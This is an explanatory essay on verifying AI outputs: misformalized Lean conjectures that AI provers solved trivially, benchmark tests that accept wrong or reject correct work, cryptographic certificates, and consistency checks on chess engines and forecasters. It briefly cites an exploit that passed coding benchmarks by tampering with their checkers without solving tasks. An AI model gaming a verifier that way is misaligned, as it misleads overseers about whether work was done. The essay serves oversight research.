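OEIS Open, the benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, contains what looks like a translation error. In 2016 N. J. A. Sloane, who founded the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), conjectured that one of its sequences matches, after a shift, a sequence printed in a figure by another author. The Lean version defined the printed sequence in terms of the OEIS one, so with a shift of zero the conjecture reduces to a(n) = a(n), which a model proved for $3. Adamczewski lists the result as proved and does not call it a misformalization, but the proof does not show that the OEIS sequence matches the one in the figure.

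Problem 978 on a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems was underspecified. It asked whether a polynomial f of degree k has infinitely many values f(n) that are free of (k − 2)th powers, meaning that no prime's (k − 2)th power divides them. For k = 3, no prime could divide f(n), so f(n) would have to be 1 or −1. If some prime's (k − 2)th power divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. Several attempts to formalize the problem exposed these gaps, and the written version now excludes both cases, along with every k that is a power of two.

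### Erdős Problem 124

A correct proof can also settle an easier problem than the one people had in mind. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Harmonic's AI system Aristotle the Lean statement of Erdős Problem 124, and Aristotle proved it within hours.

The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. Erdős published two versions. In a 1996 paper with three co-authors, the sums cannot include small powers, such as 1. In two problem collections from 1997, each base may contribute a 1.

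If the 1s are included, the proof for 3, 4 and 7 takes only a few lines. In order of size, the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. For any power M in this list, the earlier powers of 3 add up to at least (M − 1)/2, the earlier powers of 4 to at least (M − 1)/3, and the earlier powers of 7 to at least (M − 1)/6, which makes at least M − 1 in total. So if the earlier powers can make every number up to their total, adding M extends the range without leaving a gap, and every whole number can be made. The same argument works for any bases d whose fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Without the 1s the argument fails immediately, since 3 and 4 cannot make 5 or 6, and it is much harder to show that such gaps eventually stop.

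Aristotle had proved the easier version. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, commented on the proof in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server. He said the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked, but did not appear to address the harder version. He added that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997, but called this pure speculation. If Erdős did miswrite it, the error was in the original source.

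The Lean statement also had a translation error, an unintended extra hypothesis. A theorem with an extra hypothesis covers fewer cases, so the error could have weakened the result further, but Firsching and colleagues report that the proof never used the hypothesis. In a clearer failure, Aristotle found a trivial proof of Problem 480 that depended on a mistake in the formal statement, according to the mathematician John Baez.

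Lean could confirm the proof of Problem 124 automatically, but people who knew the literature had to work out which question the proof had answered. Bloom had already made similar judgments when he built the website, because Erdős stated some problems ambiguously and Bloom had to choose the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

### How common the errors are, and how people look for them

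Expert review reduces misformalization but does not eliminate it. Firsching and colleagues audited 100 reviewed statements from their collection and found 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard. Four were impossible to prove as stated, so even a solver with a correct argument for the intended claim could not have certified it. Only three were weaker than intended, which is the dangerous kind of error for an overseer because a valid proof then establishes too little. The sample included simple textbook facts and sanity checks as well as research results, so the rate for open conjectures could differ.

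Errors that make a statement easy to prove will be more common among solved problems than in the whole collection. Suppose 5% of the statements in a benchmark are trivial by mistake, and a model solves all of these and 30% of the rest. Then about 15% of its successes come from these faulty statements. An overseer should therefore examine a formal statement most carefully after a model has proved it, especially if the proof is surprisingly short.

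*Formal Conjectures* checks its open statements by regularly having AI systems try to prove and disprove them. Most of the successes, when inspected, reveal errors in how the statement was formalized. Contributors are also asked to prove simple facts about each new definition. If a definition of "prime" made 9 prime, for example, an attempt to prove that 9 is composite would fail. More than a third of the collection consists of such checks and other basic facts about definitions.

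Passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient, so someone still has to compare the formal text with the intended meaning. For another benchmark, which contains 68 Erdős conjectures, Epoch AI took 50 statements from *Formal Conjectures* and generated the other 18 automatically. Bloom reviewed each of those 18.

It also helps to write the statement before anyone has a proof, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the proof. The Jacobian conjecture was already in *Formal Conjectures* when Alpöge announced his counterexample, and a formal disproof of that existing statement confirmed the counterexample.

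### What a second checker changed

Claude Opus 4.8's score on OEIS Open depends slightly on the checking program. SafeVerify, which Adamczewski used for the main results, accepted proofs for 147 of the 492 conjectures. He then ran all the submissions through Comparator, an independent checker. Comparator did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because SafeVerify ran out of computing resources.

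The difference is small, but the five lost solutions show that a defective statement can slip past a checker.

A second checker is still no general defence against misformalization. Both programs check the proof against the same Lean statement, so if that statement is valid Lean but doesn't express the intended conjecture, both will accept a correct proof of it. Human reviewers found no misformalizations among the 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had solved earlier, but Adamczewski did not repeat that review for the larger set of new solutions.

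### What software tests establish

Most software comes with tests instead of a proof. A test runs a program on a particular input and compares the result with what the test's author expected. This function is meant to say whether a year is a leap year, and it checks whether the remainder on division by 4 is zero:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose its author writes three tests:

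- 2023 should give False.
- 2024 should give True.
- 2000 should give True.

The function passes all three, but it also returns True for 1900, which was not a leap year. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The author may even have chosen 2000 with that rule in mind, but the faulty function happens to be right for that year.

Passing each of the three tests is necessary for correctness, since every correct function gives these outputs. A test suite is therefore a finite set of necessary conditions, and passing it does not establish what the function does on other inputs. A fourth test, for 1900, would fail, and that failure is a certificate of error because anyone can run the function on 1900 and compare the result with the calendar rule. For some bugs, the user does not need to know the right output. If a program should never crash, an input that crashes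 it certifies a bug.

### Tests that reject correct programs

All this assumes that the tests are right. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, to stay compatible with an older spreadsheet program. A programmer who copied expected results from Excel would write a test that requires True for 1900. The faulty function would pass this test and a correct one would fail.

Such a test is not a necessary condition, because some correct answers fail it. In the notation of the definitions, R(x, y) ⇒ I(x, y) is false. Neither passing nor failing the test proves anything about the program. It is easy to introduce milder versions of this fault, such as requiring the exact wording of an error message or a particular order for results when the task didn't specify them.

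This matters for measuring AI systems. Each task in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a problem reported in an open-source project. The model writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and the benchmark runs tests that the project's developers wrote to check their own fix, not every possible fix.

In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of these tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and the screening discarded 68.3% overall. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

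Many faults remained even after this. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The rate among the 362 unaudited tasks is probably lower, because tests that reject correct work cause models to fail more often. Like misformalizations, these errors are unevenly distributed across the results, but they are concentrated among failures rather than successes.

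OpenAI also examined SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and estimated that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. On both benchmarks, a model's failure on a task was much weaker evidence that its patch was wrong than it had seemed from the scores.

### Wrong work that passes

Tests can also be too lenient. A year after the release of SWE-bench Verified, 26 of its 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches, according to Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*. They set out to measure such faults systematically, by testing the verifiers of several benchmarks on attempts whose correctness they knew in advance. For each task they tried to build four kinds of attempt:

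- The *reference* is the benchmark's own solution, and the verifier must accept it.
- A *no-op* does nothing, and the verifier must reject it.
- A *near-miss* falls just short of a correct solution, for example because one step is missing or one value is slightly off. The verifier must reject it.
- An *equivalent* is correct but differs from the reference, and the verifier must accept it.

For the leap-year tests, one near-miss is a function that omits the rule about 400. It classifies 2000 as a non-leap year, and the third test catches the error. Another near-miss is the function that omits the rule about centuries altogether. It passed all three tests because none of them checks a century year that wasn't a leap year, such as 1900. A correct function that applies the rules in a different order is an equivalent.

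If a verifier accepts a near-miss that really is wrong, the near-miss is a certificate of the verifier's error. But a solution that has been deliberately damaged can still be correct. On one benchmark of command-line tasks, Zhang and colleagues automatically damaged correct solutions to produce 133 attempts, and the official tests accepted 44 of them. They found that 34 of these still met every requirement, for example because the deleted line had only printed a message. The other 10 revealed faults in the tests.

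The table lists the faults they confirmed by running such attempts. For the two benchmarks in the last rows, it counts only tasks whose reference solution worked in their set-up.

| Benchmark and type of task | Tasks | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: customer service for an airline and a bank | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near-miss, and on 24 more a no-op passes the main check |
| DeepSWE: long programming tasks | 106 | 36 accept the reference patch with one block of changes removed |
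| Agents' Last Exam: specialist computing tasks | 82 | 27 accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
| MCP-Atlas: answering questions with software tools | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: command-line tasks | 33 | 6 accept a defective result |
| TB-Science 0.1: scientific computing | 39 | 3 accept a defective result |

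On the 33 τ²-bench tasks, the verifiers caught 53% of near-misses on average, so an agent that skipped a required step had nearly an even chance of passing. One evaluator in Agents' Last Exam, for survival analysis (a type of medical statistics), accepted a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers, because the evaluator searched the program's text for expected phrases and never ran the program. MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its judge, which explains how the same answer could pass once and fail the next time.

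The DeepSWE figure may be somewhat high because Zhang and colleagues treat any patch with a missing block as incomplete, even though some blocks may not be essential. When they removed single lines instead, patches for 50 tasks still received full marks, and for at least 18 of these tasks the missing line was only a comment or documentation.

They also had a language model read the verifiers' code for faults. It reported 723 in Agents' Last Exam, and a second model refuted all but 158 of them. They could test 70 of those 158 by running a counterexample, which confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks either. A suspicion from reading the code is therefore much weaker evidence than an attempt that anyone can run.

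Passing this audit is again only a necessary condition. According to Zhang and colleagues, it shows that a verifier separates the attempts they built, not every attempt an agent could produce. An agent may also attack the verifier itself. They cite an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. The benchmarks ran their checks in an environment that the submission could alter. A checker needs to run where the solver cannot tamper with it, as in OEIS Open.

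### Having a model write the checker

Veritas is meant mainly to generate verifiers for tasks that have none. A language model reads the task and writes a checking program before anyone attempts it. The model receives a list of the evidence that will be available to the checker, some rules about what to check, and, for some tasks, a library of professional rules that the task description leaves out.

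In one task, an agent must write a program that locates damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals. The agent starts with a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate. An ordinary coding agent wrote a verifier that checked only whether each answer was a point on the plate. The placeholder meets this necessary condition, so the verifier accepted it. The verifier from Veritas rejected the placeholder because it simulated damage at three known points and required each answer to be within 3 cm of the corresponding point.

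Across τ²-bench tasks, Veritas's verifiers scored 0.79 for agreement with the official verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The best of seven ordinary coding agents scored 0.73. The 0.06 lead is weak evidence that Veritas's verifiers are better, because the main results come from single runs and two runs of that agent differed by 0.08.

The generated verifiers tended to be too strict, while the official ones were more often too lenient. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A user who treated a rejection as proof of error would have discarded most of these correct solutions.

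### Proofs about a computation

Cryptographers can also prove that a particular program produced an output. This is useful when a company pays for answers from a large model but suspects that the provider is running a cheaper one. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for a modified kind of transformer. A trusted registrar publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, a short piece of data that prevents the provider from changing them later. The provider then proves that it used those weights, using the same method of polynomials and random numbers that can prove how many settings of a formula's variables make it true. The customer can check the proof without a copy of the weights or the computing power to run the model.

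Their proof covers only the network's additions and multiplications and takes the results of other operations as given. The system also assumes that the provider does not collude with a separate worker who performs some of the checks. They say that their experiments do not verify a language model's output from end to end. Even a complete proof would establish only that the model ran as registered, so a wrong answer that the model produced would still be accepted.

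A different proposal concerns whether an action complies with a policy. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates a policy into a polynomial that equals zero when the policy holds and is positive otherwise. An equation becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose an AI agent may pay an invoice only if the payment p equals the invoiced amount q and the approver a is employee 1 or employee 2. The polynomial is

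(p − q)² + (a − 1)²(a − 2)²

For a payment of 120 on an invoice for 120, approved by employee 2, the value is 0. If the agent pays 150 instead, the value is 900. The agent attaches a short cryptographic proof that the value is zero. The recipient can check the proof without repeating the calculation and, if necessary, without seeing the numbers.

If the invoice is a forgery, the value is still zero. Gabbay notes that the certificate does not show that the policy is the right one. The certificate's soundness also usually depends on assumptions about what a cheating prover can compute, whereas the interactive proofs for counting and for chess hold against a prover with unlimited computing power.

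The wrong answer 6 for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 shows how these kinds of evidence differ.

| Evidence supplied with the answer 6 | Can it be valid? | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's digital signature | Yes | The provider sent this answer |
| A proof of computation | Yes | The registered model produced 6 from this question |
| A proof that the answer meets the policy "it must divide both numbers" | Yes | 6 is a common divisor |
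| Two integers x and y with 252x + 198y = 6 | No | 6 is the greatest common divisor |

If the policy in the third row were the full definition of a greatest common divisor, a sound system would have no valid proof for 6. Cryptography can shorten a proof or keep its data private, but whether the proof shows that an answer is correct depends on the statement it proves.

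## How many errors do necessary conditions catch?

Every right answer satisfies a necessary condition, so the condition's value to an overseer depends on its *miss rate*, the share of wrong answers that also satisfy it. Casting out nines, an old check on multiplication, shows how much a single check's miss rate can vary.

A whole number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder on division by 9, because every power of 10 leaves remainder 1. To check 347 × 86 = 29,842, replace each number with its remainder:

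- The digits of 347 add up to 14, which leaves 5.
- The digits of 86 also add up to 14, which leaves 5.
- The product should therefore leave the same remainder as 5 · 5 = 25, which is 7.
- The digits of 29,842 add up to 25, so it leaves 7 and passes.

The wrong answer 29,852 fails because it leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9, while the right answer, 29,842, leaves 7. But 29,824 passes, because swapping the last two digits doesn't change the digit sum.

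A check modulo 11 rejects 29,824. Powers of 10 alternately leave remainders of 1 and −1 when divided by 11, so we can find a number's remainder by alternately adding and subtracting its digits, starting from the right. For 347 this gives 7 − 4 + 3 = 6, and for 86 it gives 6 − 8 = −2. The product 347 · 86 should leave the same remainder as 6 · (−2) = −12, which is 10. The right answer, 29,842, gives 2 − 4 + 8 − 9 + 2 = −1, which is also 10 modulo 11, but 29,824 gives 4 − 2 + 8 − 9 + 2 = 3.

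The share of errors a check misses depends on the kinds of errors the solver makes. Casting out nines misses about one in nine wrong answers if they are spread evenly across the possible remainders on division by 9. If the solver's only mistake is swapping neighbouring digits, it misses every wrong answer, because such a swap always changes a number by a multiple of 9.

### How much a pass raises confidence

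Let p be the probability that an answer is right before the check, and m the miss rate. Out of N answers, pN are right, and all of these pass. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and m(1 − p)N of these pass too. The probability that an answer is right, given that it passed, is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)m)

| Probability before the check | After a pass, m = 1 | After a pass, m = 1/9 | After a pass, m = 1/99 |
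|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.5 |

With m = 1/9, a pass is good evidence that an answer is right if the solver is right half the time, but not if the solver is right 1% of the time. In the second case, 10 of every 1,000 answers are right and 990 are wrong. The 10 right answers pass, but so do 110 of the wrong ones, so only 10 of the 120 passing answers are right. An overseer most needs help on hard questions, where p is also likely to be low.

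When m = 1, passing the check is no evidence that an answer is correct. This can happen if the solver has already run the check and gives the overseer only answers that pass.

Measuring m requires answers known to be wrong. These are scarce on superhuman tasks, and a system's mistakes on easier questions may be of a different kind.

### Why two checks can be little better than one

If two checks with miss rates m₁ and m₂ miss errors independently, a wrong answer passes both with probability m₁m₂. Casting out nines and the check modulo 11 are independent in this way when errors are spread evenly. A wrong answer passes both only if it differs from the right one by a multiple of 99, so the combined miss rate is 1/9 · 1/11 = 1/99. If a solver is right 1% of the time, an answer of its that passes both checks has a 50% chance of being right.

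A check modulo 3 has a miss rate of 1/3 on the same errors, but adding it to casting out nines catches no more of them. Any number with the right remainder modulo 9 also has the right remainder modulo 3, so the combined miss rate is still 1/9. Someone who assumed the two checks were independent would calculate 1/27 and trust the answer too much.

Independence can also fail because of the kind of error. Exchanging the 9 and the 4 in 29,842 gives 24,892, which passes both original checks. Exchanging digits two places apart always has this effect, because it changes the number by a multiple of 99.

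Errors that every check misses limit how much extra checks can help. Suppose 90% of a solver's wrong answers are careless slips, and each check independently misses one slip in ten. The other 10% come from misunderstanding the question, and every check misses them. One check then misses 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 = 19% of wrong answers. Two checks together miss 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 = 10.9%, rather than the 0.19 · 0.19 = 3.6% they would miss if all their misses were independent. Adding more checks of this kind can't bring the miss rate below 10%.

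### Testing programs without knowing the right output

Software testers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. An ordinary test needs an *oracle*, a way to tell whether the program's output is correct. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) cites Elaine Weyuker's observation that no practical oracle exists in most situations. Its own example is a program that finds the shortest path through a large graph. A tester can confirm that the path exists, but can't easily confirm that it is the shortest.

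They propose using each apparently successful test to construct new ones. In their example, a binary search for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 correctly reports position 6. The tester then searches for the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40. The program has a bug that makes it skip one entry too many whenever it moves to the right. The first test passes because the search starts at 15, in the middle of the list, jumps over 18 and lands on 25. In the next two tests, the program wrongly reports that 18 and 40 are missing.

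For shortest paths, the new tests compare one output with another. If every edge can be travelled in both directions, the distance from A to C must equal the distance from C to A. Chen and colleagues describe a program with a one-line bug. When the program finds a new route to a vertex, it records the new distance even if the old one was shorter. In a triangle with AB = 1, AC = 3 and BC = 5, the program starts from A and records the correct distance of 3 to C, then visits B and replaces the 3 with 1 + 5 = 6. Starting from C, it reaches A directly and reports 3. The two answers differ, so the tester knows that at least one is wrong without needing another way to find shortest paths.

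Rules of this kind are called *metamorphic relations*, which is another name for consistency checks. Shortest paths also satisfy a second relation: if the reported path from A to C goes through B, the distances from A to B and from B to C must add up to the distance from A to C. A program that always reported twice the correct distance would satisfy both relations.

In their survey of metamorphic testing, Segura, Sánchez and colleagues trace the technique to the 1998 report. They add that testers had already used mathematical identities to check numerical programs.

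### How many faulty programs the relations expose

In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014), Liu, Kuo and colleagues measured how well the method works on five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines. They automatically generated 4,733 variants of the programs, each with one small change, such as a different arithmetic operator. Students with three hours of training wrote 99 valid metamorphic relations for the programs.

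The researchers compared the relations with two alternatives. The weaker one detected a fault only if the program crashed or ran forever. The stronger one was a perfect oracle, because it compared each variant's output with the original program's. If the weaker method detected 100 faulty variants, the oracle 200 and a relation 150, the relation closed 50% of the gap between the two alternatives.

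By this measure, 19 of the 99 relations closed at least 90% of the gap on their own, and 55 closed at least half. At the other extreme, 14 closed less than a tenth. Combinations did much better:

| Program | Relations | Average number needed to close 90% of the gap | Gap closed by all relations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours of a point | 16 | 5 | 96% |
| Simplifying a finite automaton | 16 | 4 | 103% |
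| Packing several knapsacks | 27 | 4 | 102% |
| Multiplying sparse matrices | 22 | 3 | 118% |
| Covering a set | 18 | 6 | 100% |

Some figures exceed 100% because the relations and the oracle used partly different test inputs. The relations also exposed three real faults in the original programs, which the researchers corrected before the experiment. Of the 22 relations, 17 revealed one of these faults.

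Four assessors sorted the relations into groups of similar ones, and the researchers compared selections from different groups with random selections of the same size. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, the selections from different groups found significantly more faults, with less variation between selections. We would expect this if similar relations tend to miss the same faults.

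The results are encouraging, but they measure how many faulty programs were detected, not how many wrong answers. Each program ran on up to 1,000 inputs, and a single violation counted as detection. If a fault violates a relation on one input in a hundred, several hundred tests will very probably reveal it, but a check on any one output will usually miss it. The faults were also small random changes to working code, whereas a programmer who misunderstood the task might write a wrong program that still satisfies the relations.

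### Checking a superhuman chess engine

Fluri and colleagues applied metamorphic testing to models whose answers people cannot judge. Their general rule is that a relation P among the questions implies a relation Q among the right answers. For example, a team cannot win a tournament without surviving the group stage (P), so a model should not give winning a higher probability than surviving (Q).

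Their main subject was Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). For each rating, it looked ahead through 400 positions, or *nodes*, which Fluri and colleagues considered enough for superhuman play. They tested four rules:

- *Forced moves*: if a player has only one legal move, making it should not change who is winning.
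- *Recommended moves*: playing the move that Leela considers best should not change its rating either, apart from small differences that they did not count as failures.
- *Position mirroring*: giving White's set-up to Black and Black's to White should produce an equivalent position.
- *Board transformations*: without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.

The first three tests used positions from master-level games. The last test used randomly generated positions, because games rarely reach a position with no pawns and many other pieces.

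| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If two equivalent positions get ratings that differ by 0.5, at least one rating is off by 0.25 or more. Such failures were rare, but some were drastic. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. Without knowing anything about the position, a beginner could see that these figures contradict each other.

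More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. When Leela searched a single node, its ratings before and after a recommended move differed by more than 0.05 in 53.9% of positions. This fell to 19.5% with 400 nodes and 6.5% with 3,200. Depending on the threshold for a failure, eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Engines of similar playing strength differed in consistency. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of another engine, Stockfish, to play about as well as Leela. The version with a neural network needed 81,000 nodes, while the one with hand-written evaluation rules needed 4.1 million. Mirroring a position changed its rating by more than 0.5 in 0.9% of positions for the neural-network version and 0.2% for the hand-written version. When they limited the hand-written version to 81,000 nodes, its rate rose to 1.0%, which suggests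 that the extra search had made it more consistent.

### Looking for failures instead of sampling them

These rates depend on how the tester chooses positions. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random boards, keeps those with the largest inconsistencies, and combines and alters them to produce new ones. They ran it on Leela with 1,600 nodes and compared it with random sampling, using 50,000 positions for each method.

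The algorithm's first run found about 45 positions where a rotation changed the rating by more than 0.75, nine times as many as random sampling. This ratio is imprecise because random sampling found only about five. Two further runs of the algorithm found about 100 and 40. Differences above 0.05 were more common in the random sample, at 15.0% against 8.9%. The algorithm searched for the worst cases, so its results are not a representative sample of all failures.

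A targeted search made a bigger difference for a language model that predicts whether a legal case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the model's prediction. When Fluri and colleagues instead reworded the fact to which the model gave most weight, 50% of its predictions of no violation flipped, compared with 7% of its predictions of a violation. A model that rarely fails on random inputs can therefore still have many failures that a determined tester or an adversary can find.

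### Forecasts and bail decisions

In their forecasting experiment, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 sets of related questions about future events. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those scoring above 0.2 strong.

| Check | Example | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that women will and won't hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
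| Paraphrasing | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The predicted 100-metre record never gets slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explains only a small part of this inconsistency. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers differed strongly in 6% of cases when it was asked exactly the same question four times, compared with about 30% when the question was worded four different ways.

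GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that complex checks may stay useful as models improve. But the scores for different checks are not comparable. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so products of 0.40 and 0.36 give a score of 0.2. For negation, the two probabilities must add up to 0.8 or 1.2 to get the same score.

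They also tried to make the models more consistent by changing the instructions. When they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question first and answer both together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase is only five more failures and could be due to chance. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the same instructions reduced violations of Bayes' rule but increased paraphrasing violations. A separate attempt to improve paraphrasing consistency did not clearly help either model. The evidence is weak, but it gives no reason to expect that fixing one kind of inconsistency will fix the others.

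In the last experiment, Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 real suspects and, for each one, invented ten others who differed only in how serious their criminal record was. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each should get bail. In 78 cases (5%), its decisions moved in the wrong direction, for example from refusing bail to being undecided when the record got worse. Only 10 of these were reversals between "yes" and "no".

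The low rate does not mean that the model's bail decisions were good. Each suspect's description had only a few features, so a simple rule could produce consistent but bad decisions. Fluri and colleagues warn that, for their method as a whole, "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs", and that even a better model that passes such checks should not be trusted absolutely.

### Measuring inconsistency as a trader's profit

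In the follow-up *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) asked whether consistency can predict accuracy. To compare violations of different rules, they measured each by the profit a trader could be certain of making from the forecaster's contradictions.

The forecaster's probabilities serve as prices in a market. A trader who changes the probability of an event from a to a′ earns log(a′/a) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − a′)/(1 − a)) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss.

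Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. The trader moves both to 50%. If it rains, the first trade loses log(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.18 and the second gains log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22. If it stays dry, the amounts change places. The trader makes about 4 cents either way. No other choice of prices guarantees more, so 0.04 is the violation score. For any probabilities a for an event and b for its opposite, the score is

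−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The score is zero exactly when a + b = 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, while 89% and 1% score 0.06, although both totals are ten percentage points away from 100%. The second contradiction is worse because one forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the other implies only 1%.

Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models when they ran the tests, failed 58% of negation checks on questions from forecasting websites. This threshold is stricter than the one in the earlier study, so the result doesn't show that o1-mini is less consistent than GPT-4 was in that study.

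### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024, most of them both with and without instructions to reason before answering. They used ten kinds of check and two sets of questions, one from forecasting websites and one generated from news articles. All the events came after the models' training data ended, but the outcomes were already known, so the researchers could also measure accuracy. They did this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

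The table shows how strongly inconsistency, measured by the trader's profit, correlated with higher (worse) Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
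| Paraphrasing | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" is at least as likely as A or B alone, and no more likely than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical tests, gave higher correlations for all ten checks together, 0.85 and 0.66. Part of the correlation exists because more capable models are generally both more consistent and more accurate. However, a model's error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated less strongly with its Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38.

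The comparison covers only 14 forecasters on the website questions and 12 on the news questions, and many are versions of the same model. Twelve pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation of 0.49 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The figure of 0.92 is the highest of many calculated, so it probably overstates the strength of the relationship. The check on conditional probabilities is more convincing than the others because it did well on both sets of questions and both measures.

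Even a strong correlation between forecasters would mainly help with choosing among them. It could suggest which model is more accurate on average before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks for this purpose, on questions about events up to 2028.

### What happened when researchers removed the contradictions

The prices that give the trader the largest guaranteed profit are consistent, so they can replace the original forecasts. In the rain example, the corrected forecasts are 50% and 50%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model a question and at least one related question, finds these prices, and returns the corrected answer to the first question.

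One correction does not remove every contradiction. Suppose a model outputs 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase of it, and 70% for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Correcting the first answer with the second gives about 55%, but correcting the second with the third gives about 65%, so the corrected answers still differ. The researchers therefore repeated the process up to four times. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four rounds.

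| Correction | Violation of the corrected rule, before and after | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrasing | 0.036 to 0.003 and 0.013 to 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation nearly eliminated negation violations, but it made the forecasts less accurate and raised the average violation of the rule about P(A and B) from 0.062 to 0.131. The last row uses the rule that the probability of A must equal the average of its probabilities with and without B, weighted by how likely B is. This correction reduced violations of all ten rules and slightly improved accuracy. Paleka and colleagues conclude that correcting for one rule does not reliably improve accuracy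 or consistency with other rules.

They do not explain why the corrections had such different effects. Perhaps the model forecasts less accurately when a question contains a negation, so combining the two answers gives a worse forecast than the better answer alone, while paraphrases and related events provide several estimates of similar accuracy, whose errors partly cancel.

A forecaster can also pass the negation, paraphrasing and expected-evidence checks without knowing anything about the world, by answering 50% to every question. Passing all ten checks should be harder, but the researchers could not afford to correct for all of them repeatedly. They estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, even with a small model.

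## When do necessary conditions together determine the answer?

Casting out nines and the check modulo 11 each miss many wrong products, and some products pass both. But several weak conditions can settle an answer completely if no wrong answer satisfies all of them at once. In the earlier notation, the conditions I₁, …, Iₖ *determine* the answer if, for all x and y,

I₁(x, y) and … and Iₖ(x, y) ⇔ R(x, y)

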